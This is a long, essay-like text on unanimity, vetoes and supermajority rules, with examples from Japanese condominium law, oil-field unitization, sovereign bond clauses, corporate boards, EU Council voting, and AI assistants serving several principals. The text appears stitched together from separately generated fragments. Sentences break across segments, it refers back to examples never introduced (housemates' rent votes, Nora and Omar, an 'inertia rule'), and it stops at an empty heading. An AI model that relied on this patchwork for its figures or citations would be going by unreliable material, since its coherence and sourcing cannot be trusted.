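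Amendments to Japan's condominium laws that took effect in April 2026 lower the approval threshold for redevelopment and add other ways to carry it out (Jones Day, *Overview of Japan's Amended Condominium Redevelopment Promotion Law*, 2025). The draft discussed in 2024 would have lowered the threshold for rebuilding from four-fifths to three-quarters, according to Chambers' *Real Estate 2026*. The threshold for some alterations to common areas can now fall from three-quarters to two-thirds. Under the old rule, owners sometimes could not carry out necessary work or took a long time to agree on it, according to Chambers' *Amendment of the Act on Building Unit Ownership*. South Korea has made a similar change, lowering the consent needed to set up a reconstruction association from 75% to 70%, The Asia Business Daily reported.

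Japan's reform also deals with owners who don't vote. If a rule counts all owners, anyone who has moved away or died without known heirs in effect votes no. In a building with 80 owners, a four-fifths rule requires 64 votes. If eight owners can't be traced, 64 of the other 72 (89%) must agree. If 16 can't be traced, all 64 of the others must agree.

Decay makes this worse because older buildings attract fewer buyers, so more apartments stand empty, the repair fund runs short, and poor management drives out more residents. The number of missing owners can rise just as the building needs major work. Under the new law, a court can exclude untraceable owners from the count, and the Japanese magazine Friday reports that some decisions now depend on the votes of those who attend the meeting. In the building with 16 missing owners, excluding them would reduce the votes needed from 64 to 52 without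 overriding anyone who had objected.

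## Evidence from firms, their owners and their creditors

Companies should find it easier than families to agree. They mostly want money from a shared oil field or a loan, so those who gain from a change can usually compensate those who lose. When companies still fail to agree, we can largely rule out losses that money can't make up for as the cause.

### Oil under many owners

An oil reservoir often lies under land that belongs to many people, who lease drilling rights to different firms. Under the rule of capture, an American legal doctrine, oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. Because oil flows underground toward any well, each firm drills fast to get the oil before its neighbors do. In 1927 and 1928, firms on the Hendrick field in West Texas drilled one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 per well, although one for every 80 acres would have been enough (Libecap and Wiggins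 1984, *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*).

Fast pumping also releases the gas pressure that pushes oil upward, which leaves much of the oil trapped. A federal board estimated in the 1920s that competing firms recovered 20–25% of a field's oil and that controlled pumping could recover 85–90%.

The most complete remedy is *unitization*, in which one firm operates the whole field and the others take agreed shares of the revenue. A weaker remedy is for the firms to keep their own wells but limit output. If they agree on neither, they race to drill, which wastes much of the oil.

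### How many firms can agree

Libecap and Wiggins compared attempts to limit output on the five largest fields discovered in Oklahoma and Texas between 1926 and 1935. The third column of the table gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration as the actual firms. On Yates, one of the six firms owned 71% of the wells, so the field counts as having 1.9 firms. The study's text and table give different totals for Oklahoma City.

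| Field | Firms | Equal-sized equivalent | Private agreement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 6 | 1.9 | within two months | full compliance |
| Oklahoma City | 10 or 18 | 5.0 | within one month | worked at first, then broke down |
| Hendrick | 18 | 10.0 | none | state limits worked |
| Seminole | 27 | 14.0 | none | state limits worked |
| East Texas | 147 | 64.6 | none | state limits failed without troops or federal controls |

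Five fields are a small sample, but the cost of drilling doesn't explain the pattern. Wells were cheapest on Yates and East Texas, which had opposite results. At Oklahoma City, 57 more firms arrived between December 1929 and February 1932, 45 of them with fewer than five wells each, and the private limits collapsed.

Part of the difficulty is the number of firms. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) considers a party that gains b if nobody vetoes a proposal and can secure a smaller gain, s, by vetoing it. If each of the other n − 1 parties independently holds back from a veto with probability q, going along is worthwhile only when

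b·q^(n−1) ≥ s.

If b is twice s and there are six parties, each must think that every other party is at least 87% likely to go along. The figure rises to 97% with 27 parties and 99.5% with 147. The paper notes that communication between the parties, or a better proposal, can change the result.

The firms' interests also differed. A firm with most of the wells bears most of the damage from lost pressure, while a small firm can profit by draining its neighbors. In the Oklahoma City field, every challenge to output limits and every violation of them that Libecap and Wiggins found in published lists came from small firms. The drilling race was a bad default for the field as a whole but a fairly good one for these firms.

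Large firms could sometimes win small firms' consent by accepting the quotas that small firms preferred, which allowed a fixed output per well. Small firms could then raise their share by drilling more wells, but such quotas wasted part of the gain from cooperating. Officials in East Texas adopted them and still couldn't get the small firms to comply, and the rules contributed to the drilling of 23,000 unnecessary wells at $26,000 each, about $600 million in all. A plan that wins everyone's consent can therefore be much worse than the best one available.

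### Unanimity in Texas and 63% in Oklahoma

*The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) compared places with different rules for unitization. Texas required every firm on a field to agree. From 1945, Oklahoma let firms holding 85% of the acreage bind the rest, and it lowered the threshold to 63% in 1951. Wyoming's oil was largely on federal land, where a majority was enough and firms usually agreed before anyone had found oil.

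| Share of output from fully united fields | 1948 | 1955 | 1965 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 58% | 55% | 70% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | 9% | 25% | 30% | 38% |
| Texas | 0% | 4% | 16% | 20% |

Antitrust law effectively banned unitization in Texas until 1949, so the state's zero for 1948 doesn't reflect the unanimity rule. Oklahoma still stayed well ahead of Texas for the next 26 years.

It is harder to say how much of the gap the voting rule caused. After controlling for field size and depletion, Libecap and Wiggins estimate that Oklahoma's policy raised its united share by an average of 37 percentage points relative to Texas. But Oklahoma's actual share averaged only about 26%, so the estimate implies that its share would have been below zero under Texas rules. Their estimate for 1975 alone, 14 points, is more believable. Land ownership patterns may also explain part of the difference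 between the two states' laws, according to *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization*.

Records of individual fields give more direct evidence. In a random sample of 261 Oklahoma agreements, 134 had less than full approval, with support ranging from 67% to 99%. If unanimity had been required, about half of the agreements would have failed as written. Some might have passed with different terms, since the students in Miller and Vanberg's experiments made more equal offers when everyone had a veto.

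In Texas, firms often united only parts of an oil field and left out the firms that refused to join. The Slaughter field ended up with 28 separate areas. To stop oil from crossing the boundaries, their operators spent about $156 million on 427 injection wells that production itself did not require.

### Disputed shares

Wiggins and Libecap (1985) found in *Oil field unitization* that the main obstacle to a deal was disagreement about what each lease was worth. A firm learns about the rock under its own lease by drilling, and its rivals have little reason to trust its figures. On the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60–100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

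Suppose two firms would earn $100 million between them by drilling separately and $150 million by uniting. If each believes its own lease would bring in $80 million if drilled separately, they will demand a total of at least $160 million to unite. No division can satisfy both, even though uniting would raise their combined income by half. Either firm might also be exaggerating its estimate, which is the problem the earlier theorems on private information address.

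The shares were also permanent. Once a single operator closes some wells and turns others into injection wells, nobody can tell which lease the oil would have come from, so the firms can't correct a bad estimate later. Limits on output were easier to accept partly because each firm's share adjusted as its wells declined.

On federal land, firms avoided most of these disputes by agreeing to divide revenue by acreage before they knew where the oil was. Timing seems to have mattered at least as much as majority rule. On older federal fields, where firms had drilled before negotiating, talks were slow and often failed, as they did in Texas. Salt Creek, Wyoming's largest field, was unitized 22 years after its discovery. An assistant's principals might likewise find it easier to agree on how to share savings before they know who will produce them.

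Small firms that opposed unitization also opposed laws that would have let others force it on them. Texas permitted voluntary unitization in 1949, but only after strengthening the bill's unanimity requirement. Bills to let a majority bind the rest failed repeatedly over the next 26 years. A group that starts with a unanimity rule may be unable to abandon it later, because those who benefit from the veto will defend it.

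Most American states have since passed unitization laws, according to *Significant Cases in Oil and Gas Law* (Rogers, 2011). Ohio's threshold is 65%. When the oil company EOG applied to unite 68 tracts there, it and its partners held drilling rights to about 80% of the area, and 14 tracts were at least partly unleased (EOG, 2022).

Overriding a refusal doesn't always improve the outcome. Smith and Libecap (2000) warn in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* that a compulsory solution can unavoidably harm some of the parties. Mohan and Goorha (2011) argue in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction* that unitization can reduce the total gain, because the contracts cannot cover everything that might happen. Some firms that refuse may therefore have sound objections to the plan rather than be holding out for more money.

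### Bonds and the creditors who refuse

A government that can't repay its bonds usually asks the holders to accept less. Suppose it owes 100 creditors £1 million each but can raise only £60 million. If everyone accepts an equal cut, each receives £600,000. If 99 accept and the government pays the last one in full to avoid a lawsuit, the holdout gets £1 million and the others each get only about £4,000 less than they would have with an equal cut. All 100 creditors therefore have the same incentive to hold out, and the offer fails if too many of them do.

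Until 2003, most government bonds issued under New York law let each holder refuse any change to the payment terms. Argentina stopped paying its bonds in 2001. By 2010, after two offers, holders of about 93% of the debt had exchanged it for new bonds worth much less. Some of the remaining holders sued, and in 2014 a New York court's orders prevented Argentina from paying the new bonds unless it also paid these holdouts in full. Argentina defaulted again and settled with most of them in 2016. Under the old contract, a small minority could thus enforce the original terms against both the debtor and the other creditors.

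*Collective action clauses* let a supermajority of creditors bind the rest. Bonds under English law had long contained them, and Mexico's use of a 75% threshold in 2003 helped make them standard in bonds under New York law. But creditors voted on each bond separately, so a holdout could block a change to a small bond's terms by buying just over a quarter of it. If a $500 million bond trades at 30 cents on the dollar, a blocking stake costs about $37.5 million.

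In 2014 the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published model clauses that allow a single vote across many bonds. The single vote requires 75% support, so if it covers $20 billion of debt, a blocking stake at the same price costs $1.5 billion. All the creditors must receive the same offer or the same choice of offers, so the majority can't spare itself at the minority's expense. A similar condition would have stopped the housemates' rent votes, in which three people cut their own bills by raising the fourth person's.

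Argentina used newer clauses when it restructured about $65 billion of bonds in 2020. Holders of 93.5% accepted, almost the same proportion as had consented to its earlier restructuring by 2010. This time the clauses bound most of the remaining creditors, which raised the share exchanged to 99%.

*Restructuring Sovereign Bonds* (Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch, 2021) studied 23 restructurings since 1994 and found that collective action clauses reduced holdouts. Separate votes on each bond were not enough to ensure high participation, and a single vote across all bonds worked best in simulations. Creditors might charge more for bonds that are easier to restructure. *Do Collective Action Clauses Raise Borrowing Costs?* (Eichengreen and Mody, 2004) found that the clauses lowered borrowing costs for more creditworthy borrowers but raised them for less creditworthy ones.

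### Directors who keep a bad chief executive

Even directors who know one another's preferences can reject a change they all consider an improvement. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) explains this with a model of repeated decisions. Each new policy becomes the default for the next vote, so a director may prefer to keep a bad policy because colleagues will later be eager to replace it.

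Suppose two directors, Ruth and Sam, can replace the chief executive only if both agree. Both value the current one at zero a year. A candidate available only this year is worth 4 a year to Ruth and 1 to Sam. Next year, a second candidate may appear who is worth 1 to Ruth and 4 to Sam.

If they hire the first candidate, Ruth will veto the second, and Sam will get 1 in each of the two years. If Sam vetoes the first candidate, he gets nothing this year, but Ruth will accept the second because a gain of 1 is still better for her than keeping the present chief executive. Sam therefore does better by vetoing the first candidate if he thinks the second is more than 50% likely to appear. If the second candidate never appears, the company keeps a chief executive whom both directors wanted to replace.

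Sam can veto the first candidate without lying. He thinks the candidate is better than the present chief executive, but he prefers the consequences of a veto. An assistant that knew his preferences perfectly would face the same obstacle if it took his hopes for next year into account. It could avoid the problem by making the appointment expire after a year and restoring the old default for the next vote. Sam could then accept the first candidate without weakening his position.

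The model also implies that a more diverse board can deadlock more often, because its members expect to disagree more in the future. A chief executive might welcome directors who are biased against him if their disagreements with the rest of the board help him keep his job. These results are theoretical and don't show how many boards behave this way. But they add a cause of entrenchment that the counting model leaves out, because in that model any unanimous improvement goes ahead.

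### Committees and risk

Unanimity can also make an organization more cautious than its members. In *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, Csaszar and Eklund (2026) use a mathematical model to find the utility function that would make one person choose as a committee does. Each member judges a project with some random error, so a higher utility means a higher chance of approval. Under unanimity, the committee's chance of approving a project is the product of its members' chances, which the model converts back into a utility.

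The committee's utility for a project is usually close to that of the member who likes it least. If both members dislike the project, the committee's utility is even lower, because both must approve and each is unlikely to. In one of Csaszar and Eklund's examples, a bet wins or loses 10. One member assigns the win a utility of 15 and the loss −5, and the other assigns them 25 and −35. The committee's utilities are about 15 and −40, so it needs a 73% chance of winning to favor the bet. If either member could approve the bet alone, the organization would need only an 11% chance.

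On the same figures, the two members acting separately would need chances of winning of 25% and 58%, so the committee appears more cautious than either member. But this assumes that the committee weighs up the two results as one person would. If each member instead judges the whole bet and then votes, about 98% of the time both will approve a bet that has a 65% chance of winning.

The next table applies both methods to larger committees. All members are alike, and each assigns a utility of 10 to the win and −10 to the loss.

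| Members | Winning chance needed if the committee acts as one person | Chance that all approve a bet with a 60% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 68% | 78% |
| 5 | 86% | 53% |
| 10 | 93% | 28% |

The second method gives smaller effects, but unanimity still makes a larger committee less likely to take a good bet. Random errors of judgment are enough to produce the refusals, even though the members want the same thing. This assumes that the members err independently and don't discuss the bet before voting.

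A group is cautious in a different way when its members have opposed tastes. Csaszar and Eklund imagine a university department in which one side wants theoretical researchers and the other wants empirical ones. The department can agree only on candidates near the middle, and it approves even the most acceptable candidate only about 20% of the time, so the post is likely to stay empty.

Refusing a bet is cautious only if carrying on as before is safe. A company that is running out of money may take a bigger risk by rejecting a new plan than by trying it.

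### Managers with several constituencies

When nobody has a veto, disagreement can leave a manager freer to act. The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that a manager told to pursue many objectives in effect has none. If a plan raises profits but lowers market share, a manager responsible for both can't tell whether it is an improvement. The manager can also justify almost any decision by citing whichever objective it serves, so owners can't hold the manager to account.

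A random project has a 50% chance of improving any one measure of success, but a 97% chance (31/32) of improving at least one of five independent measures. Vague duties to many groups therefore give the decision-maker more discretion as groups are added, as the free-choice rule does.

Jensen proposed a single objective, the firm's long-run market value. He still wanted managers to consider workers and customers, because a firm needs their cooperation to prosper. But market value, like the housemates' total, can rise while one group loses heavily. Sen's range of weights would limit both the losses and the manager's discretion. If a pound to one group could count for at most three times as much as a pound to another, a manager could not defend a plan that gained shareholders £1 million and cost workers £4 million.

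Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, used a German reform to study what happens when another group gets seats on the board. The reform ended a requirement for workers' representatives to hold a third of the supervisory board's seats, but only in stock corporations founded after August 10, 1994, so they could compare firms founded shortly before and after that date. They found that worker representation had no effect on wages. Investment did not fall in firms with worker representatives and may have risen.

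This is good evidence that adding a constituency doesn't have to slow a firm down, but workers with a third of the seats can't block a decision that the shareholders' representatives support. *What Does Codetermination Do?*, a review by Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022), finds that worker representation generally has no effect or a small positive one. One of its explanations is that the laws give workers little power.

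Workers hold half the board seats in German companies with more than 2,000 employees, although the chair, whom shareholders can choose, has a second vote to break ties. In *Capital, Labor, and the Firm*, Gorton and Schmid (2004) found that the stock market valued companies with equal representation 31% lower than those where workers held a third of the seats. But the rule depends on company size, so the two groups also differ in other ways. The lower valuation could also reflect workers receiving more of the firm's income rather than the board making fewer decisions.

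## Evidence from public agencies and councils of governments

Shareholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares, but the parties and officials who run a government usually have to keep working together. Political scientists have therefore studied which arrangements let a government change its policies and which prevent change.

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses the term *veto player* for any person or body that must agree before a policy can change. A president, a chamber of parliament or a party in a coalition can be one. He judges how easily a government can change a policy by the size of the set of alternatives that all its veto players prefer to the status quo. He notes that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", because the existing policy doesn't always continue when nobody acts.

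### A city budget with five veto players

Suppose a city spends £50 million a year on roads and £50 million on schools. The mayor wants £10 million more for roads, and the city assembly wants £10 million more for schools. Each side prefers whichever budget is closer to its ideal on a chart with road spending on one axis and school spending on the other.

The budgets that the mayor prefers to the present one then fill a circle centered on the mayor's ideal budget, with the present budget on its edge. The assembly has its own circle, and the two sides can agree only on budgets in the overlap. The table shows how much of the mayor's circle remains acceptable to everyone as more officials gain a veto.

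| Veto player added | Ideal change for roads | Ideal change for schools | Share of the mayor's circle that all accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | +£10m | none | 100% |
| Assembly | none | +£10m | 18% |
| Treasurer | +£5m | +£5m | 18% |
| Auditor | −£5m | +£8.7m | 6% |
| Taxpayers' board | −£10m | −£10m | 0% |

The treasurer's veto has no effect because the treasurer's ideal lies between the mayor's and the assembly's. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls this absorption and proves that it holds for any number of veto players and issues. If a newcomer would block a proposal that every existing veto player prefers to the present policy, the newcomer's ideal is closer to the present policy and all of theirs are closer to the proposal. A line midway between the two policies, at right angles to the line that joins them, therefore separates the newcomer's ideal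 from the others, so it cannot lie among them.

On a single left–right scale, absorption becomes common as a group grows. If everyone's views are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that a newcomer falls outside the range of the n existing members is 2/(n+1), which is two in three for the third member and one in 14 for the 28th. The chance is higher with several issues, because a newcomer who is extreme on any of them adds a new constraint. Even so, a large group whose disagreements follow a few familiar lines loses far fewer options with each new member than the model of independent rankings predicts.

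Where the final budget falls within the overlap depends on who writes the proposal. If the mayor can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the mayor's best offer adds about £7.1 million for roads and £2.9 million for schools, which the assembly would barely accept. If the assembly makes the offer, the figures are reversed.

### Labor laws and other reforms

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested veto player theory on laws and decrees about working hours and working conditions in 15 Western European countries between 1981 and 1991. He used an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labor law. Governments produced fewer significant laws when their veto players were further apart ideologically. Governments that lasted longer or differed more from the previous government produced more.

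The sample contained only 75 significant laws, an average of five per country over the whole period. When Tsebelis looked at each type of government separately, the effect of ideological distance was statistically significant only for *minimal winning cabinets*, coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left.

Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They read more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and recorded about 5,600 reforms of welfare, labor, economic and tax policy in 13 countries over 20 years. Ideological distance made no measurable difference across all governments, but in minimal winning cabinets the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the parties agreed most closely to 14 when they were furthest apart.

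The difference between types of government supports the theory's explanation, because disagreement reduced reform where each party had a veto. In a coalition with votes to spare, the other parties can pass a law without the one that objects. A minority government needs votes from the opposition, so its own members' views don't show who can block it.

But even the most divided of these coalitions still passed reforms at two-thirds of the top rate. The study counts reform measures without weighing their importance, so if divided governments also passed smaller reforms, they may have lost more than a third of their capacity for change. Angelova and colleagues also found that governments introduced about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank, which fits the earlier result that a bad default makes agreement easier.

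When governments do become deadlocked, the results depend on the policies they already had. Tsebelis describes research by Robert Franzese on budget deficits in rich countries. Countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing pattern, so Italy continued to run high deficits and Switzerland low ones. Daniel Treisman found something similar for inflation in 87 countries. Federal systems, which have more veto players, kept inflation low in most developed countries and high in most developing ones.

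### From fifteen governments to twenty-seven

The Council of the European Union, in which ministers from the member governments vote on laws, comes close to a natural experiment because its voting rule depends on the subject and its membership has grown from six to 27. Most laws need a *qualified majority* of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Subjects that require unanimity include foreign policy, the admission of new members, the long-term budget and the harmonization of indirect taxes, according to Antena 3's *Germania vrea ca UE să renunțe la regula unanimității în luarea deciziilor*.

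Until 1987, the Council usually decided by unanimity even where the treaties allowed a majority vote. Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) explain that the governments wanted to adopt 282 measures to complete a single market, and that the entry of Greece, Spain and Portugal had just made the membership more varied. Most governments concluded that they would have to relax the unanimity rule. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of laws followed and the single market was complete within five years. The new rule does not fully explain this result, because the governments already wanted these laws when they adopted it. Still, they gave up their own vetoes to get the laws, which the small Texan oil firms refused to do.

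The next large test came in May 2004, when EU membership rose from 15 to 25, and forecasts were pessimistic. *Gridlock after Enlargement?* (Hertz and Leuffen, 2009) cites a calculation by Richard Baldwin and Mika Widgrén that assumes every government is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal. The chance of a qualified majority drops from 7.8% with 15 members to 2.8% with 25 under the same rules. It rises to 3.6% under the voting rules introduced later that year, then falls to 2.1% with 27 members.

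Hertz and Leuffen also ran a simulation in which governments had positions on a single scale. With a wide but fixed spread of views, about 10% of proposals passed unanimously with six members and 2% with 27. Under independent yes-or-no preferences, the same growth would make unanimous approval about two million times less likely. The fall in the simulation was only fivefold because many of the additional governments held views within the existing range.

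In a study of more than 13,500 EU laws and decisions adopted between 1976 and 2008, each additional member was associated with a fall of about 2.1% in monthly output, after controlling for treaty changes, the number of proposals and the long-term growth of EU business. At that rate, ten new members would reduce output by 19%, whereas the chance of a qualified majority was predicted to fall by 64%. Even the 19% figure is uncertain, because the effect disappears if the long-term trend is left out.

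In the month before the 2004 enlargement, the Council adopted nearly four times as many acts as otherwise expected. Governments seem to have hurried decisions through before ten more countries could vote on them. Any fall in the number of acts after enlargement would then be partly due to this rush, which complicates the comparison between the two periods.

Evidence on whether enlargement slows EU lawmaking is mixed. In *Too big to run?*, Hertz and Leuffen (2011) analyzed the directives, regulations and decisions that the European Commission proposed between 1976 and 2006, and found that a larger membership slowed them down. But directives, which set goals for each country to write into its own law, passed faster after the 2004 enlargement. More than 60% of those proposed between then and 2012 became law within two years, compared with slightly less than half of those proposed in the preceding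 decade. Both findings can be true, because the Council and the European Parliament had also begun to settle more laws at an early stage, which could have outweighed the delay from extra members.

Nobody has found that EU decision-making collapsed. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, examined voting records, minutes and 52 interviews in a 2007 study. It concluded that fears of gridlock had been unfounded or greatly exaggerated, according to European Sources Online's *How the EU wheels kept on turning* (2007).

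### Why enlargement did not stop the Council

The voting rule is part of the explanation. By 2004 unanimity was the exception, so most of these studies show how adding members affects decisions made by supermajority. They provide much less evidence about groups in which every member has a veto.

The new members' interests also overlapped with those of the older members. The new members seldom voted as a bloc, except on environmental laws, and a proposal that divided them usually divided the older members too. Fisheries laws show how much the type of member can matter. Hertz and Leuffen found that each additional country with a strong interest in catching fish, such as Spain or Portugal, was associated with about 31% more of these laws. After they accounted for this, the total number of members no longer had a clear effect.

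Governments can also trade support across laws, as Nora and Omar did with the dinner and the dog. The Council suits this kind of exchange because the same governments meet repeatedly and decide on many subjects.

The last explanation is less reassuring. The Commission writes the proposals and has little reason to submit one it expects to fail. Output could therefore stay steady even as more ideas never reach a vote, or as laws change less than they once would have. Hertz and Leuffen's *Group size and formalization* compared outcomes on specific disputes before and after the enlargement and reported the first evidence of a growing bias toward the status quo. An assistant's designer should likewise be wary of a high approval rate if the assistant proposes only what it expects everyone to accept.

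### Russian assets, Ukraine and the veto

Foreign policy is a better test of unanimity. Suppose each EU government independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a proposed sanction. The chance that none objects is 21% with 15 members, but only 6% with 27. Under EU rules, an indifferent government can abstain without blocking a unanimous decision.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens without a decision. The EU's sanctions on Russia expired every six months unless all the governments renewed them, so any one government could have released the Russian central bank's frozen assets by refusing to renew. In December 2025 the Council used an emergency economic power, which requires only a qualified majority, to keep about €210 billion of these assets frozen indefinitely. Hungary and Slovakia opposed the step. Although no government had changed its mind, a single government could no longer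 release the assets with a veto.

That month, EU leaders also agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion, which the EU would borrow on financial markets. To win the consent of Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia, the others excused them from sharing the cost. Hungary later held up the loan, according to ParlamentníListy.cz's *Už je to tu zase. Tlak na konec veta v EU*. Compensation can remove a government's financial reason to object, but the government can still use its veto to pursue other aims.

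Hungary also blocked sanctions that most member governments supported against extremist Israeli settlers in the West Bank. In this case the default was no sanctions, and the Council had no comparable way around the veto.

In September 2026, 11 countries, including Germany, France and Spain, asked the EU's foreign policy chief to look for ways to use majority voting more often. They also wanted more governments to abstain instead of objecting, and asked them to stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. Governments also link disputes to trade support across laws, but this lets a government hold up a decision it barely objects to until the others make concessions.

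In October 2026, the European Commission was planning to introduce majority voting on foreign policy, tax fraud and the intermediate steps of joining the EU, according to Nakanune.ru's *Еврокомиссия может лишить страны ЕС права вето на санкции и расширение* (2026). Governments would keep their vetoes over a country's candidate status and its final admission. The Commission was also considering temporarily limiting the veto of new members that depart from EU standards.

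Smaller countries fear that larger ones would outvote them. ParlamentníListy.cz also lists France and Belgium among the skeptics, though both signed the September letter. Abolishing the foreign policy veto altogether would require every government's consent, so any one of them could block the change, much as under the Texas unanimity rule. The German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, wants to end the veto before the European elections of 2029.

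### Agencies with several political masters

When politicians can't agree on a law, the officials who carry it out still have to act. A food safety agency must decide how many restaurants to inspect even if the president and parliament disagree about the right number. Their disagreement can give the agency more freedom.

Tsebelis credits this argument to the political scientists Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott, whose 1996 article modeled an agency under several political institutions. The agency sets a policy, and the politicians can replace it only by agreeing on another, so a policy is safe if there is no alternative that they would all prefer.

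Suppose the president wants 40,000 inspections a year, one chamber of parliament wants 55,000 and the other wants 70,000. All three must approve any law that overrules the agency. If the agency carries out 45,000, the president will refuse to raise the number and both chambers will refuse to lower it. They would also fail to agree on a change to any other number from 40,000 to 70,000. At 80,000, all three would vote for a reduction. The chamber that wants 55,000 does not affect this range, because its preference lies between the other two. If all three wanted 55,000, they would overrule the agency whenever it chose a different number.

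If each principal's ideal is a random point on a scale from 0 to 100, the safe range for n principals covers an average of (n−1)/(n+1) of the scale.

| Principals | Average share of the scale that is safe for the agency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 82% |

The same percentages give the chance that principals who start from a random default can't agree on any change. With five principals, an assistant under the inertia rule would be unable to act two-thirds of the time, while an agency that may act first could choose from two-thirds of the scale without being overruled. The principals disagree equally in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether their consent is needed to adopt a policy or to reverse one.

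Courts and central banks provide some evidence for the model. While the Council decided by unanimity, governments could rarely overturn a ruling of the European Court of Justice by changing the law, and the court made its most important decisions on European integration. Jenna Bednar, John Ferejohn and Geoffrey Garrett found that the court became less active after the Council adopted majority voting. Susanne Lohmann found that Germany's central bank was more independent when opposing parties controlled the two houses of parliament. Nicos Alivizatos compared several countries and found that judges were most active where there were many veto players.

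These results, which Tsebelis collects, are consistent with one another, but none comes from an experiment. The European court may have become less active partly because it had already settled the largest questions. The central bank finding is harder to attribute to other causes, because control of the German legislative houses changed several times while the bank's legal position stayed much the same.

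Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell compared Britain, where one party usually controls the government, with the United States, where Congress and the president share power. They concluded that American politicians write long, detailed laws to bind their agencies, partly because they expect to lose control of those agencies later. A British government can simply give its officials new instructions.

Tsebelis replies that politicians with separate vetoes can constrain an agency only if they agree on the details. If they don't, they pass a vague law or none, and the agency fills the gaps. An agency that answers to many politicians may therefore have little freedom on questions they settled in the law and a great deal on questions that arose later. The same would apply to an assistant whose instructions were negotiated between departments.

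### What an assistant inside an agency inherits

An assistant in a public agency would rarely need to invent a default, because laws and procedures already provide many. Some countries reuse last year's budget if parliament fails to pass a new one. Kathleen Bawn's study of German spending, which Tsebelis describes, shows how such a default can preserve an earlier bargain. When the Social Democrats joined the government in 1966, spending on their priorities rose. In 1969 they became the senior party in a new coalition, but their partner wanted lower spending. Neither party could shift the budget in the direction it wanted, and spending on those priorities stayed the same.

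Deadlines can matter as much as votes. Britain's House of Lords has killed bills it had no power to veto by delaying them until an election. Permit applications face a similar problem. Suppose five departments must each review an application within 60 days, and each independently has a 90% chance of finishing in time. All five finish in only 59% of cases. In the other 41%, the application fails if the law treats silence as refusal, but goes through if the law treats silence as approval and no one has already objected. The assistant could help applicants more by reminding a slow department than by finding a better compromise.

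Absent members can make a majority harder to reach, as untraceable apartment owners did in Japan. The European Parliament has this problem when it needs a majority of all its members to amend a law, so its leaders held more of its votes on Wednesdays, when more members were present. An assistant that manages calendars could easily schedule votes in the same way.

A single policy can sometimes take several legal routes, each with its own veto players. When President François Mitterrand refused to sign the French government's ordinances, the right-wing majority passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. An assistant that knows the procedures could find a route around a veto in seconds. Its principals should decide whether it looks for one, since a department that loses its veto this way may have agreed to share the assistant only because it had that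 veto.

Legislatures also avoid deadlock by delegating a whole subject to another body. The United States leaves interest rates to its central bank instead of asking the president and both chambers of Congress to agree on each change. An assistant could have similar authority over routine matters, such as scheduling inspections, while larger decisions still required everyone's approval.

The designer must then decide how the departments can reverse a decision. Suppose an assistant serves five departments and interprets an unclear rule in a new way, and each department is independently as likely to prefer the old interpretation as the new one. If all five must agree to restore the old interpretation, they will do so only one time in 32, so the assistant's choice will usually stand even if four of them dislike it. If any one department can restore the old interpretation, as under the inertia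 rule, the new one stays in place only one time in 32. Letting three of the five reverse it would give each outcome an even chance.

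## Evidence from AI assistants that serve several users

Researchers have measured how well AI models schedule meetings for a group, how often groups of models settle on one answer, and whether an AI mediator brings people's opinions closer together. Almost none of this work directly tests a unanimity rule, which would require an assistant that follows the inertia rule on behalf of principals who want different things.

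### From one principal to many

The formal problem grew out of *assistance games*, in which a robot acts for a person but must learn that person's preferences from their behavior. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to a robot that serves several people and maximizes a combined measure of their payoffs, such as the sum. This robot is never paralyzed, and neither is one that follows Critch and Russell's rule.

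When an assistant learns what several people want by watching them, they have a reason to mislead it. Suppose an assistant watches how housemates set the thermostat for a week and then runs the heating all winter. Nora prefers 22 degrees, but by setting the thermostat to 26 she can move the assistant's estimate of the best compromise closer to 22. Fickinger and colleagues showed that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on insincere ballots also applies to this kind of misleading behavior, and they wrote a program that computes how one person should behave to mislead such an assistant.

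To lie, though, Nora has to put up with a room at 26 degrees. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proved that everyone does best by being honest if people care enough about the direct results of their own demonstrations, compared with what the robot does later. In one example, three people vote on three options. If each voter also benefits directly from the option they vote for, the share of possible preferences for which an insincere vote helps the voter falls from a third to a ninth. This protection weakens as the assistant takes on more. For Nora, one hot week matters little compared with a whole winter at the temperature she wants.

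In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood give each principal a separate agent. In their example with two self-driving cars, a car scores 6 if it is alone on the highway and 2 if it is alone on the beach road. If both take the same road, congestion lowers both scores. The best average they can reach is 4, with one car on each road, however skilled the agents are. Anyone who measures paralysis likewise needs to distinguish an assistant that overlooks an acceptable change from a group that has no acceptable change available.

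### Finding a time that suits everyone

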